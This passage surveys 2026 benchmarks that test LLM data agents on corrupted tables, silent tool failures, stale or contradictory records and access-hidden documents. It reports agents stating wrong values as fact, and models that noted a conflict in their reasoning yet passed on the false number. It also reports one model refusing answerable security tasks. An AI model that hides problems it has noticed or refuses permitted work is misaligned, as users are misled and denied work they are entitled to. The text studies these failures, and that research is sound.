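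The models tested in RADAR date from 2025 or earlier. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on RADAR's tables in August and September 2026: Qwen Plus, MiniMax-M2.5, GPT-5 Mini, GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. None of these was among the strongest models of late 2026, which appear to have no published RADAR scores.

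Their main experiment separates finding an error from handling it. Human reviewers went through 154 damaged tables and recorded which cells were wrong, whether those cells affected the answer, and how to repair them. Three of the models then answered each question from the damaged table, from a copy with the relevant errors marked, and from a copy with the repairs already made. With code, they got these percentages right:

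| Model | Damaged | Errors marked | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 46.8 | 56.5 | 98.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47.4 | 58.4 | 97.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.3 | 33.8 | 92.9 |

The models could do the calculations almost perfectly once someone else had repaired the table. Marking the errors raised scores by only about 8 to 11 points, which could be due to chance, even though the prompt told the models to correct each marked value or exclude its row. So these models had more trouble deciding what to do about errors than finding them. The markers may have caused some trouble by turning numbers into text that a program had to clean up, but that cleanup is routine and probably doesn't explain why scores were 39 to 59 points lower than with repaired tables.

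Without code, GPT-5 Mini scored 37.0% on the repaired tables, so it still struggled with arithmetic. With code, it scored 47.4% on the damaged tables. A year earlier, o4-mini had averaged about 62% across the five kinds of damage. The comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues used a subset of the tables, but it gives no sign that newer small models have solved the problem of damaged data.

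Zhang and colleagues also asked the models only to list the rows with relevant errors, and varied where those rows appeared in the table. Without code, GPT-5 Mini found every such row in 43.9% of tables when the rows were near the top and in 60.6% when they were near the bottom. Models also missed more of these rows when they were far apart. Row order did not affect the right answer, so a careful check should not have depended on it.

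In this task, code helped some models find errors. With code, GPT-5 Mini found all the bad rows near the top in 68.9% of tables, and the position of the rows mattered less. MiniMax did worse with code than without, partly because nearly a quarter of its submissions were invalid. So a model can use code to find errors when that is its whole task, but it may go straight to the calculation when it has a question to answer.

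The team then tried a practical remedy. A model inspects five shuffled copies of the table, a program merges the lists of suspected errors, and a code agent checks them, following detailed instructions for repairing each kind. This raised accuracy by between 3.8 and 18.5 points across the five models but required extra calls. With this method, Qwen Plus got 64.9% of all 313 tables right, but it still got 39 of 111 answers wrong when its merged list contained every relevant error.

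In 13 of the 154 damaged tables, the reviewers found no error that affected the answer, although every damaged table in RADAR is supposed to contain one. Either the reviewers missed those errors or some of the planted errors did not affect the answer.

### Damage that leaves no right answer

Every damaged table in RADAR still has an accepted answer, but about 1,200 instances in *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cannot be answered from their files. The researchers started with questions that could be answered from a set of files, then deleted essential data or added contradictions that nothing in the files could resolve. The models could explore the files with code. The correct response is to decline or ask for clarification, and to give the right reason. A full refusal scores 1, and a response that mentions the problem but answers anyway scores one half.

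All eight models did badly, including several leading ones from around the first half of 2026. GPT-5.5 scored highest, averaging 24.21%, while Claude Sonnet 5 got 13.58% and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 6.98%. Adding a warning to the prompt that the data might be damaged improved the scores, especially for the stronger models, but they stayed low.

This is partly due to how the test defines success. A model that drops incomplete rows and averages the rest is following RADAR's instructions, but it may get no credit on this test. Some users would also prefer a labeled estimate to a refusal, but such an estimate earns only half credit. However, when Shi and colleagues examined failures in one of their two sets of questions, about three quarters were unsupported answers that mentioned no problem, which would be unacceptable under any scoring rule.

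Contradictions were by far the hardest for the models. The average score across all eight was 16.49% when data were missing and 0.46% when data conflicted. A deleted column can make a program fail, which forces the model to look for the reason, but a program given two conflicting values still runs, uses one or both of them, and returns a number.

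## Experiments on whether agents notice and report a problem

When an agent gives a wrong answer without mentioning any problem, it may have missed the fault or noticed it and not reported it. A change to the instructions might be enough if models can recognize faults but mention them only when asked, but if they can't recognize faults, companies need better models or better data. RADAR can't separate these cases because it warns every model in detail and grades only the final answer.

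### The same data with and without a hint

*Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, by Chen and Arifuzzaman, introduces DiscRun-Bench, which tests whether an agent notices a problem separately from whether it can handle one named in the prompt. The agent gets raw files, such as river measurements, a loan registry or a shop's sales, and has to prepare them for analysis and explain what it did. The files contain traps. For example, a list of S&P 500 companies may put all the ticker symbols for one date into a single cell. Code that reads only the first symbol produces a normal-looking table that follows one stock instead of the whole index.

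The benchmark has ten families of tasks, with 33 versions in all. Each family has one version whose prompt gives no hint and two or three versions with a hint. The data and the traps are the same within a family, so comparing its versions shows the effect of the hint.

Two programs score the agent's values and caveats separately. One compares the values with the correct ones, and the other searches the agent's explanation for keywords that indicate a caveat about each problem. A run passes only if the values are correct and the explanation includes the required caveats. If only one of these conditions is met, the result is "partial".

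Chen and Arifuzzaman define two caveat rates:

target rate = required caveats that the agent gave ÷ all required caveats

unhinted rate = problems the agent reported without a hint ÷ all problems the prompt didn't name

Suppose a file has three problems, and the prompt names one and requires a caveat about it. If an agent reports that problem and one of the other two, its target rate is 1 and its unhinted rate is one half. The overall caveat rate uses the target rate for versions with a hint and the unhinted rate for versions without one.

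### Results for four models

The team varied how much the agent knew. At the lowest level, the prompt was only a general request to clean the data and prepare it for analysis. Other runs described a specific task, with or without a hint, and some added documentation, such as notes on the dataset and lists of what its codes mean. The table shows how many tasks each model passed, with one run per task:

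| Model | General request (of 5) | Specific task (of 10) | Task and hint (of 23) | Task, hint and documentation (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 7 | 16 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 5 | 13 | 13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between the first two columns is smaller than it looks, because the general request covered only five families. In those five, Sonnet passed one task with the general request and two with the specific one, and Haiku passed two with each.

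In Chen and Arifuzzaman's results, Sonnet passed 70% of the tasks both with and without hints, although they write that its pass rate was much higher with hints. Hints did help it on individual tasks. On the loan registry task, Sonnet got a partial result after 19 rounds without a hint, but it passed two of the hinted versions, after 11 and 16 rounds.

GPT-4o-mini and Flash-Lite mostly failed before caveats could affect their scores. GPT-4o-mini often ran out of rounds or filled its context, and Flash-Lite gave up after fewer than three rounds on average. Most of their submissions lacked a required field or had it in the wrong form, so their scores are weak evidence of what they noticed.

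Sonnet and Haiku reported some kinds of problem far more often than others. Sonnet reported an issue with units in all 19 of its chances, and Haiku did so in 18 of 19. But when a file didn't match the documentation of its own format, Sonnet reported the mismatch in only 1 of 19 chances and Haiku in none of 18. A general tendency not to report problems would not produce this difference. Perhaps the models write about units because analysts routinely do, or perhaps they never compared the file with its documentation.

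Documentation helped on some tasks and hurt on others. On a task that required merging World Bank figures with another source, Sonnet passed without documentation, but when given documentation it kept exploring until it ran out of rounds. On a food inspection task, Sonnet failed without documentation and passed with it. That failure was partly due to an incidental formatting problem, so the documentation may not explain the improvement. On the same task, GPT-4o-mini repeated terms from the documentation in its explanation but didn't apply the documented policy in its code.

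In 22 of 147 runs, Haiku wrapped an otherwise acceptable answer in an extra layer of formatting, and the grading program rejected the whole submission as invalid. Sonnet did this in 2 of 148 runs, and the other two models never did. A developer who saw only the pass rates would have mistaken these formatting errors for failures of analysis.

### Plan, run, verify, resolve

To find out whether Haiku could give the missing caveats, Chen and Arifuzzaman put it through a procedure called Plan-Run-Verify-Resolve. It follows a pattern that is common in data agents, and the same code runs on every task:

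1. Plan: the model reads the task once and writes a short orientation, with the goals, the files it will probably need and the topics the answer should cover.
2. Run: the agent does the task in its usual loop, with the orientation added to its instructions. It is free to depart from the orientation where the data contradict it.
3. Verify: the model reviews the submitted answer, and an ordinary program checks the format of each file. If the program finds a format error, the answer fails whatever the model thinks of it.
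4. Resolve: after a failure, the agent tries again with a list of corrections. If it has used up its budget or the problem can't be fixed, the procedure flags the task for a person.

The team compared Haiku with and without the procedure on 39 combinations of task and prompt, three times each, and ran Sonnet without it for reference:

| Model | Caveat rate | Mean score | Passed | Tokens per task (millions) |
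|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 alone | 0.74 | 0.71 | 46% | 0.32 |
| Haiku 4.5 with the procedure | 0.90 | 0.90 | 62% | 0.37 |
| Sonnet 4.6 alone | 0.85 | 0.82 | 67% | 0.50 |

With planning, Haiku's mean score rose by about 25%. It overtook Sonnet on score and caveats at roughly a quarter of the list price, though Sonnet still passed slightly more tasks outright. Without a hint naming the problem, planning raised the rate at which Haiku gave the required caveats from 0.57 to 0.74, close to the 0.76 it reached with a hint and no planning. So planning improved caveats about as much as naming the problem did, and it didn't require anyone to know the problem in advance.

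Chen and Arifuzzaman attribute 57% of the gain in score to planning and 48% to more tolerant answer parsing, which accepted the extra packaging around answers. Retries after self-critique added only 6%, and tasks that got worse offset 10%. Self-critique probably helped so little because the reviewing model read the answer but ran no new checks on the data, so it had little evidence for catching mistakes.

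### How far the result supports "elicitation"

Chen and Arifuzzaman conclude that silent failure is "substantially an elicitation problem", meaning that models can often give the missing caveats but nothing prompts them to. Their best evidence is that the model and the data stayed the same and the procedure included no information about the particular traps, so Haiku must have been able to give at least some of the caveats it had left out.

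It is less clear how much of the gain in score came from planning, mainly because of the packaging problem. The team could regrade only about 30% of the affected answers, and half of those recovered. Tolerant reading could therefore explain anywhere from 14% to 71% of the gain. If it explains 71%, planning would account for only about a third. The team also couldn't measure how the packaging affected the caveat rate, so some of the caveats counted as new may have been in Haiku's answers all along, where the grading program couldn't read them.

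Keyword scoring adds more doubt, because a planning step that lists topics for the answer will lead to longer explanations with more of the right words, whether or not the agent has examined the data. Neither caveat rate counts unnecessary caveats, so an agent that recited every common data problem would score well. A partial check excluded the few task families that share some vocabulary with the planning and verifying prompts, and the caveat rate still rose by at least 0.125.

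The 39 combinations also come from only ten families, and versions within a family share their data, but the significance tests treat all 39 as independent. The gain is probably real, since the rate rose clearly in 16 combinations and fell clearly in 3, but its size is uncertain. It may also be specific to Haiku, since GPT-4o-mini and Flash-Lite gained nothing from the procedure and the team didn't try it on Sonnet.

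### When there is nothing to notice

Telling the agent to check its results is a simpler way to try to elicit caveats, but it made little difference in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026). The paper tested the ordinary and reasoning versions of the same model, Haiku 4.5, with and without an instruction to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what the agent expected. Some results contained a planted fault, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing. The agents treated these faulty results as a problem in 60.6% of cases without the instruction and 59.6% with it.

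Across all six models, the agents reacted to 91.3% of explicit error messages but only 58.8% of plausible wrong values. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked, so part of the 58.8% is likely to be general suspicion. Kraishan could judge only from what the agents wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault and said nothing counts as having missed it.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) helps explain why such instructions fail. Agents were asked to count the records in a catalog that met two or three conditions. The catalog sometimes ignored or misread a condition and returned a wrong count with no error. The agent saw only the count, so it couldn't tell whether the number was wrong. Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, gave a wrong answer 74.0% of the time,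 and 73.3% of the time when the prompt urged caution and allowed them to say that the count couldn't be determined.

Extra queries can supply the missing evidence. For any conditions A and B, a working catalog must satisfy

count(A and B) + count(A and not B) = count(A)

Suppose a catalog has 90 liver samples and ignores any filter on sex. It will return 90 for liver samples from women and 90 for all the others. The counts add up to 180, so at least one must be wrong.

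Dip and colleagues had a program run this check and warn the agent when a count failed it. The warning alone made little difference to most models. They gave far fewer wrong answers once the prompt also said that "cannot be determined" was an acceptable answer. These are the percentages of wrong answers when the catalog was faulty:

| Condition | Seven open-weight models (mean) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
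|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 74.0 | 89.4 | 62.3 | 59.0 |
| Warning | 70.1 | 11.3 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| Warning and permission to abstain | 18.2 | 2.3 | 35.9 | 45.1 |

Elicitation works only when the agent has evidence of a fault, and its effect varies widely between models. With the warning and permission, the wrong-answer rates of individual open-weight models ranged from 0% to 59%. Caution also reduced the GPT-5.6 models' accuracy with a working catalog from 92.1% to 78.7%.

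Telling the models to be more careful could not have helped in the people-search test by Li and colleagues, because the service never showed them which terms it accepted. They could only guess at synonyms such as "cybersecurity" and "infosec".

### Noticing a fault and keeping quiet

Agents sometimes receive evidence of a problem and do not use it. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, asked five agents for India's current population but replaced the up-to-date figure in the tool response with one from the 2011 census. The response included the year, yet three of the five agents presented the old figure as current.

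An agent can even identify the fault and still pass on the wrong value. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave agents arithmetic problems and altered the numbers returned by the program the agents ran. In the runs where the final answer repeated the false number, one Qwen model had mentioned a conflict in its reasoning 87.9% of the time and another 96.0%. In most of these runs, the correct value also appeared in the reasoning.

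Yang and colleagues tested 14 models with web search and with the altered arithmetic, and only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content included a warning to the user. In the arithmetic tests, the Qwen models, at least, mostly failed to report the problem rather than to notice it. Other models may differ, since two small GPT-5.4 models mentioned a conflict in only 4.1% and 13.8% of such arithmetic runs. However, OpenAI provides only summaries of its models' reasoning, and these could have omitted some mentions.

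An agent that notices a fault may still handle it badly. Kraishan compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. After a fault, the reasoning models were 9.3 percentage points less likely to report a problem and 10.4 points more likely to change their next action, but they were no better at completing the task. Among cases with the same type of fault, agents that noticed it recovered somewhat more often, partly because some models were better at both noticing and recovering.

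### Records hidden by access rules

Companies also hide records from agents on purpose. An agent that works for a junior employee should not be able to read the legal department's files, and a search that leaves them out is working correctly. The agent's answer may still be wrong because it lacks the information in those files. The search result looks much like truncated data, except that the agent can't retrieve the missing records with another tool call.

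*Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) tests whether models admit that their evidence is incomplete. The benchmark has 72 invented tasks, split evenly between company acquisitions, compliance audits and security incidents. Each task comes with six short documents, and in 58 of the tasks the model cannot access a document that matters. In one acquisition task, the visible memos suggest that the deal can go ahead with caution, but a hidden annex reveals an uninsured liability serious enough to block it. The right response is to make no recommendation and report that the liability annex is missing.

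There are four measures:

1. Answer correctness compares the answer with the best one the agent could have given. If the visible documents are enough, this is the full answer. If they aren't, it is either a partial answer or no answer, depending on the policy for that task.
2. Completeness awareness records whether the agent correctly judged its evidence to be complete or incomplete. There are two ways to be wrong, a false claim of completeness and needless doubt.
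3. Gap-report quality measures how well the agent identified what was missing, which access rule hid it and which of its claims were affected.
4. The unsafe completeness rate is the share of incomplete tasks in which the agent's answer looks complete and has no correct report of the gap.

Tallam first scored fixed rules in place of a model. On the acquisition tasks, a rule that always answers from the visible documents and never mentions a gap gets 58.3% for correctness, but its unsafe completeness rate is 100%. Adding a warning to every incomplete answer lowers the unsafe rate to zero without changing correctness. A third rule, which also withholds the answer when policy requires it, gets full marks on everything. These scores show that the grading distinguishes good behavior from bad, but the rules are apparently given information about which tasks are incomplete, while a real agent has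 to work that out for itself.

Models did much better than the silent rule. These are their results on the acquisition tasks, in percent:

| Model | Unsafe completeness | Answer correctness | Gap-report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0 | 67.7 | 74.0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 58.6 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.8 | 46.9 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 41.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Haiku | 28.6 | 48.8 | 37.6 |

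On the acquisition tasks, Claude Haiku made an incomplete answer look complete in 6 of 21 tasks (28.6%), and GPT-4o did so once. No model did this on the compliance audits. Only the Claude models tried the security incidents, and they didn't do it there either. But Haiku was too cautious on the security incidents, refusing to answer in 21.4% of the cases where it could safely have given at least a partial answer. A company therefore can't assume that a model's behavior in one department will carry over to another.

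An unsafe rate of zero does not by itself show that a model performs well, since Llama 3.1 8B also achieved it with poor answers and vague gap reports. The evidence is incomplete in 58 of the 72 tasks, so a model that always doubted its evidence would usually be right. Only the other 14 tasks can reveal a false belief that something is missing, and only three of those are about acquisitions. Constant doubt would be much more of a nuisance in a company where most questions can be answered in full.

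The models also had a hint that records were missing. In the liability example, one visible document states that restricted compartments are excluded, which Tallam describes as an explicit signal that the agent should act on. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model draws the right conclusion from a notice about missing records. An agent may get no such notice when a search tool returns only ten of fourteen orders.

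## Experiments that corrupt one tool response in the middle of a task

When a data agent gives a wrong answer after a dozen tool calls, the cause may be one bad tool response, a misread question or a poor query. To isolate the effect of a bad response, researchers run the same task twice and change a single tool response in one of the runs. For example, one run might get the true record of an order and the other a record with a false status. The question, the tools and all earlier responses would be the same, so if the agent then behaves differently, the changed record is the likely cause.

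It is only the likely cause because agents behave somewhat randomly. Kraishan found that two runs of the same model on the same task, with no fault in either, left the simulated system in the same state only 63.3% of the time. When one run contained a planted wrong value, the figure was 60.4%, which is hardly lower. A researcher who expected a perfect match would have blamed the fault for a failure rate of almost 40%. (The wrong values did harm that this measure misses, since an agent can misinform the user without changing any stored data.)

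Mazumder and Lia reduce the randomness by recording every tool response from a clean run and replaying them in the faulty run with one changed, so that only the agent's own choices can vary. Other tests mix many faults together. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) disturbed tool responses in several ways, and GPT-5.2's score on customer-service tasks fell from 0.81 to 0.61. The drop is the combined effect of these faults, so it doesn't show how much each kind contributed.

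### Four versions of one order record

Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, removed the randomness altogether by fixing the whole conversation. They used the retail tasks of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent with 16 tools serves the customers of a simulated shop. Each task comes with a reference list of correct tool calls. The team replayed these calls up to one that looks up an order, and then gave the model, Qwen3-8B, one of four responses:

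| Version | What the model received | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The true record | 53 |
| Error message | The shop system's own error text and no record | 53 |
| False status | The record with its status changed to another of the seven legal values | 46 |
| Wrong identifier | The record with a valid-looking payment identifier that isn't this customer's | 37 |

Only 53 of the 114 tasks had a suitable order lookup, and some records lacked the field the team wanted to falsify. The shop's database stayed correct, so the false fields contradicted what every other tool would have returned.

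The agent should react differently to these faults. An error message gives it no information about the order, so it should try again and, if that fails, say that the record is unavailable. When a field is false, the agent has a complete record that conflicts with something else, so it should check an independent source, such as the customer's profile. Repeating the lookup may not help, because if the tool reads an outdated copy, it will return the same outdated value, and the agent may mistake the repetition for confirmation.

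### Measuring how unexpected a response is

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so researchers can calculate how unexpected any text is to it. This quantity is called surprisal. Xu and colleagues calculated it twice for each response x and took the difference:

S0(x) = −(1/|x|) · log P(x | the tool's schema)

S1(x) = −(1/|x|) · log P(x | the tool's schema and the whole conversation so far)

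G(x) = S1(x) − S0(x)

Here |x| is the number of tokens in the response, and the schema is the formal description of the tool. S0 is high when a response doesn't look like something the tool would return. S1 is high when the response doesn't fit the schema and the conversation taken together. G is normally negative, because the conversation makes a true record easier to predict. A contradiction should move G up towards zero.

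Suppose the model gives every token of a true record a probability of 0.5 when it has only the schema, and 0.9 when it also has the conversation. Then S0 is 0.69, S1 is 0.11 and G is −0.59 (calculated before rounding). If a wrong identifier reduces the record's average fit with the conversation to the equivalent of 0.8 per token, S1 rises to 0.22 and G to −0.47. S0 doesn't change, because the false record still looks like a normal record.

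The team also measured how the response affected the model's next step. The model had 17 possible actions, the 16 tools and a reply to the customer. The entropy of its choice is

H = −(π₁ log π₁ + π₂ log π₂ + … + π₁₇ log π₁₇)

where π₁ is the probability of the first action, and so on. Entropy is zero when the model is certain what to do, 0.69 when it is torn equally between two actions, and 2.83 when all 17 are equally likely. It doesn't show which action the model prefers, so the team recorded that separately.

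### What each fault did

The table counts the cases in which each measure changed from its value with the clean record. The last row leaves out cases where the model was already almost certain of its next step:

| Change | Error message | False status | Wrong identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 rose | 53 of 53 | 25 of 46 | 18 of 37 |
| G rose | 45 of 53 | 26 of 46 | 30 of 37 |
| Preferred action changed | 15 of 22 | 6 of 20 | 0 of 16 |

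The error message raised S0 every time because it looks nothing like an order record. With the false fields, S0 was about as likely to fall as to rise.

The wrong identifier raised G in 30 of 37 cases. All 30 were among the 31 cases in which the customer's true identifier had already appeared in the conversation. In the other six, nothing in the conversation contradicted the false identifier. The false status did not consistently raise or lower G. Customers describe the state of an order in their own words, so the model would have had to work out from the description and the shop's policy that the status was wrong.

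Entropy was not very informative because the model was usually almost certain of its next step, with a median entropy of about 0.005 when the records were clean. Changes in the model's preferred action were more informative. Counting every later step as well, the error message changed the preferred action 28 times, 16 of them to rereading a record. The false status changed it 15 times, never to rereading. In nine of those cases the model switched to a tool that changes records, and eight of the nine involved the same tool.

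This is probably because an order's status determines what the shop's policy allows. If a shop accepts returns only of delivered orders, a false "delivered" makes a return look like the correct next step. A fault like this can be inconspicuous and still lead the agent to change a customer's order. The wrong identifier, by contrast, was often unexpected to the model but never changed the preferred action.

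These counts support only limited conclusions. Qwen3-8B has only 8 billion parameters, and the experiment covers one shop and one kind of lookup. The replay always continued with the reference calls, so the model never acted on its preferences. It is therefore unknown how often a live agent would have changed the wrong record, or whether it would have caught the mistake later. Even with clean records, the model's preferred action two calls after the lookup differed from the reference in a third to a half of cases. Eight changes went to a single tool, so a quirk of this benchmark could explain much of the pattern.

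The measures are also not yet practical for detecting corrupted responses. Each result is a difference from a clean response, which a working agent doesn't have. The most reliable signal, a rise in S0, detects error messages, which an ordinary program can already recognize.

### When asking again helps

Live experiments support the distinction between failed and false responses. Mazumder and Lia gave five agents ten scenarios for each type of fault. On average, the agents handled 8.6 of 10 timeouts correctly but only 5.0 of 10 stale responses and 5.2 of 10 contradictions. When they made the weakest agent, which was based on Llama, retry automatically, it handled all 10 timeouts correctly, up from 3. Its score on stale data stayed at 3 or 4 out of 10 with every remedy they tried.

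Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, varied both whether a fault was visible and whether it lasted. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 400 tasks. Visible faults were error messages, and hidden ones were well-formed responses with wrong contents. An agent recovered if it retried successfully, found another route, or stopped when no route was left. These are the average recovery rates when the prompt warned of possible tool failures and suggested how to recover:

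| Fault | First call only | Every call |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Wrong contents | 27.7% | 17.6% |

When the fault affected only the first call, one more call would have been enough, whether the tool had returned an error message or a wrong value. The agents called again after an error message but mostly did not after a wrong value. They did even worse without the warning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks with working tools. When the first response was wrong, it completed about 28% with the warning and about 6% without it.

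Of these tests, the one in *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) is closest to a data agent's work. Agents answered questions about small tables of data such as sales and stock, and a program altered what the tools returned while leaving the tables intact. For example, a tool might report that store A had the highest revenue, 450,000 dollars, when the table listed that amount for store B. A range check can't catch this because 450,000 is plausible, but the agent can find the error by reading the rows.

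Tao and Yin ran 118 tasks with a GPT model in three agent frameworks. Corrupting a tool response lowered the success rate from 92–99% to 59–67%. The effect of receiving a bad response was larger than this drop, since in 14% to 26% of the runs the agent never received an altered one. When only the first response was wrong, repeating the whole task worked well, even without an instruction to check anything. When later responses could be wrong too, some agents checked their result and still gave the false answer.

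*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan et al., 2026) found the same pattern with encyclopedia searches. A Qwen model scored 44.8 out of 100 with good results, 22.3 with no results and 4.7 when every result was misleading. It scored 39.1 when only the early results were misleading, so one bad response does limited harm if good evidence follows.

Experiments that corrupt a single response and then let the tool recover probably overstate how well agents handle faults in company data, because most of those faults persist. A database copy made last night gives the same answer all day, and a search with a limit of ten returns the same first ten orders each time.

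### Part of the data or none of it

Xu and colleagues treat their error message as the extreme case of an incomplete response, one in which nothing of the record survives. A response with some of the records is more dangerous. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents tasks with real files and databases. At the same point in 27 tasks, the tool returned partial data, a valid but empty result, or a message that the data were unavailable. Every task had another route to the right answer. The results, in percent:

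| Response | Correct | Wrong answer stated as fact | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0 | 35.2 | 22.8 |
| Empty result | 55.6 | 19.8 | 24.7 |
| "Unavailable" | 60.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

The agents did best when the tool returned no data and explicitly reported this. In a typical failure, an agent received only half of the rows, added them up, and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750.

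Kaynar and colleagues' wider test, with nine types of fault, suggests that repeated failures do not lead agents to make up answers. When the data were partial or garbled, the agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs, so most wrong answers came from agents that had accepted the first response. Agents that kept retrying a visibly failing call mostly admitted failure in the end.

This also limits what instructions can do. Telling the agents never to invent a value reduced wrong answers after a denied permission from 15% to 6%, but after partial data the rate went from 38% to 40%. Judging by the data they could see, the agents weren't inventing anything. A second, stronger model that monitored the work cut wrong answers across all faults from 17.3% to 10.8%, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% after partial data, because a sum of the rows received is consistent with those rows. When the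 agents weren't allowed to reason before acting, wrong answers after partial data rose to 52%.

### When the model already knows the answer

An agent that accepts a false record may be unable to tell that it is false. Yang and colleagues therefore asked questions that models could often answer without tools. For web search, they used 418 factual questions and rewrote the search results to support a wrong answer. For a question about Germany's chancellor, different versions used a plausible answer (Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor), an unrelated one ("11") or an invented name. Besides its tests with altered arithmetic, the team planted false claims in document summaries written by another model.

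They measured two rates:

adoption rate = runs whose final answer used the false content ÷ runs that received it

override rate = the same share, counting only questions the model got right without the tool in at least two of three tries

These are the averages for 14 models when the false content was plausible or, for calculations, when the number was off by a factor of no more than two:

| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
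|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summary | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Calculation | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Even unrelated answers such as "11" ended up in the final answer in 12.6% of search runs. Larger models generally adopted wrong answers less often, but not with every tool. On a smaller set of 90 questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the plausible wrong answer about half the time. When they had answered correctly without searching, they still adopted it in 33% to 40% of cases.

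The 68% shouldn't be taken as an estimate for databases. Yang and colleagues removed the correct answer from the search results, so further searches could not find it, whereas a company often has the true value in another table. The false answer also appeared in fluent prose on the edited web pages, while a database returns a bare value. The calculation test is closer to a database in that respect, but the models could do most of those sums themselves, whereas no model can work out a company's revenue from memory.

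Other parts of the study apply better to agents that query databases. Many of the plausible wrong answers had once been correct, so they are effectively stale data. Models adopted the false answer in 59.7% of runs when the fact never changes and in 76.6% when it changes fast, probably because they were less sure of the current answer. A company's order data change fast and are also absent from the model's training, so the model has even less knowledge to check a false value against.

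Errors also compound when an agent looks up a fact and then calculates with it, as data agents often do. When both the lookup tool and the calculation tool were corrupted, accuracy on such tasks fell from over 98% to between 20% and 26%.

Six of the models adopted 40.2% of the wrong calculations when a tool returned them, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same calculations. The conditions also differed in other ways, including whether the model could run code, so trust in tools may not explain the whole gap.

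Telling models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls lowered the rate at which they adopted false results from 40.2% to 30.4% for calculations and from 75.4% to 70.0% for search, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools worked. Telling them to compare results with their own knowledge lowered the rate for search further, to 67.6%, but made them reject some correct results. Training the models to resist false results had limited success.

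The models' internal activity contained more information about the altered results than their answers did. In three open-weight models, a simple classifier that read this activity just after the first calculation result could tell altered results from correct ones almost perfectly. Some of this accuracy may be due to obvious oddities, such as the reversed signs in half of the altered results. Still, the finding fits with the behavior of the Qwen models that wrote the correct value in their reasoning and then reported the false one.

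## Simulated companies with outdated and contradictory records

An outdated table in a company usually leaves traces, such as a replacement table, a memo announcing the change, and an analyst's copy of the old version. An agent could use these traces to work out which table to trust. Testing this requires the data of a whole company, because a false value that researchers insert into one tool response has no such traces.

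Researchers can rarely use a real company's data. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) points out that such data are confidential, and that the practice environments offered by software vendors hold few records and no history. Real data also come without an answer key. *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) notes that people who see only the final state of a database have to reverse-engineer the right answers, which is slow and error-prone. If researchers invent the company, they know its history and can compute the answers.

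### Public data made inconsistent

The Data Agent Benchmark by Ma and colleagues uses public datasets that the team rearranged to resemble company data. Hasura, which co-developed the benchmark and sells a data agent called PromptQL, interviewed its business customers in six industries, and the team based the changes on those interviews. One of them, a project-management software company, kept customer and task records in one database, support tickets in a second, invoices in a third, sales records in Salesforce and documentation in another system. Its analysts had to link sales records to customers by matching company names, including pairs like "IBM" and "International Business Machines".

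The team reproduced such problems in three ways:

1. They spread each dataset over at least two database systems, so no single query can reach all of it.
2. They changed identifiers so that they no longer match between tables. Some changes follow a rule, such as a different prefix in each table. Others vary from row to row, such as stray spaces or the misread characters that scanning produces.
3. They deleted columns that would have made a question easy and had GPT-4o work the values into free text. A restaurant's location, for example, may appear only in its reviews.

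The correct answers come from the original data. One query is for all English-language fiction with a perfect average rating. The agent must find each book's language in a sentence of product details, then look up its ratings in another database under a different identifier. All three agents in the revised paper answered the queries about books correctly in 93% of attempts.

In the first version of the benchmark, which had 54 queries on 12 datasets, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, got 38% right on a single attempt. The revised version has 104 queries on 17 datasets. GPT-5.5 has the best score on it, at 57%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 48%. No agent answered any query about patents correctly, partly because the dates appear in many forms, such as "March the 18th, 2019", and the agents' text-matching patterns never covered them all.

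Agents have improved more than the rise from 38% to 57% suggests, because the five new datasets are harder. On the original 12, the scores in the revised paper average about 63% for GPT-5.5 and 60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Scores also depend on the program around the model. Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 50% on those 12 datasets in the revised paper, but the GitHub user esagduyu (2026), in *LabRat (Claude Sonnet 4.6)*, reported 58% for an agent that used the same model and did not receive the hints given to the paper's agents. esagduyu submitted this result to the benchmark's public leaderboard, which EPIC Data Lab and Hasura PromptQL open to anyone who runs every query at least five times.

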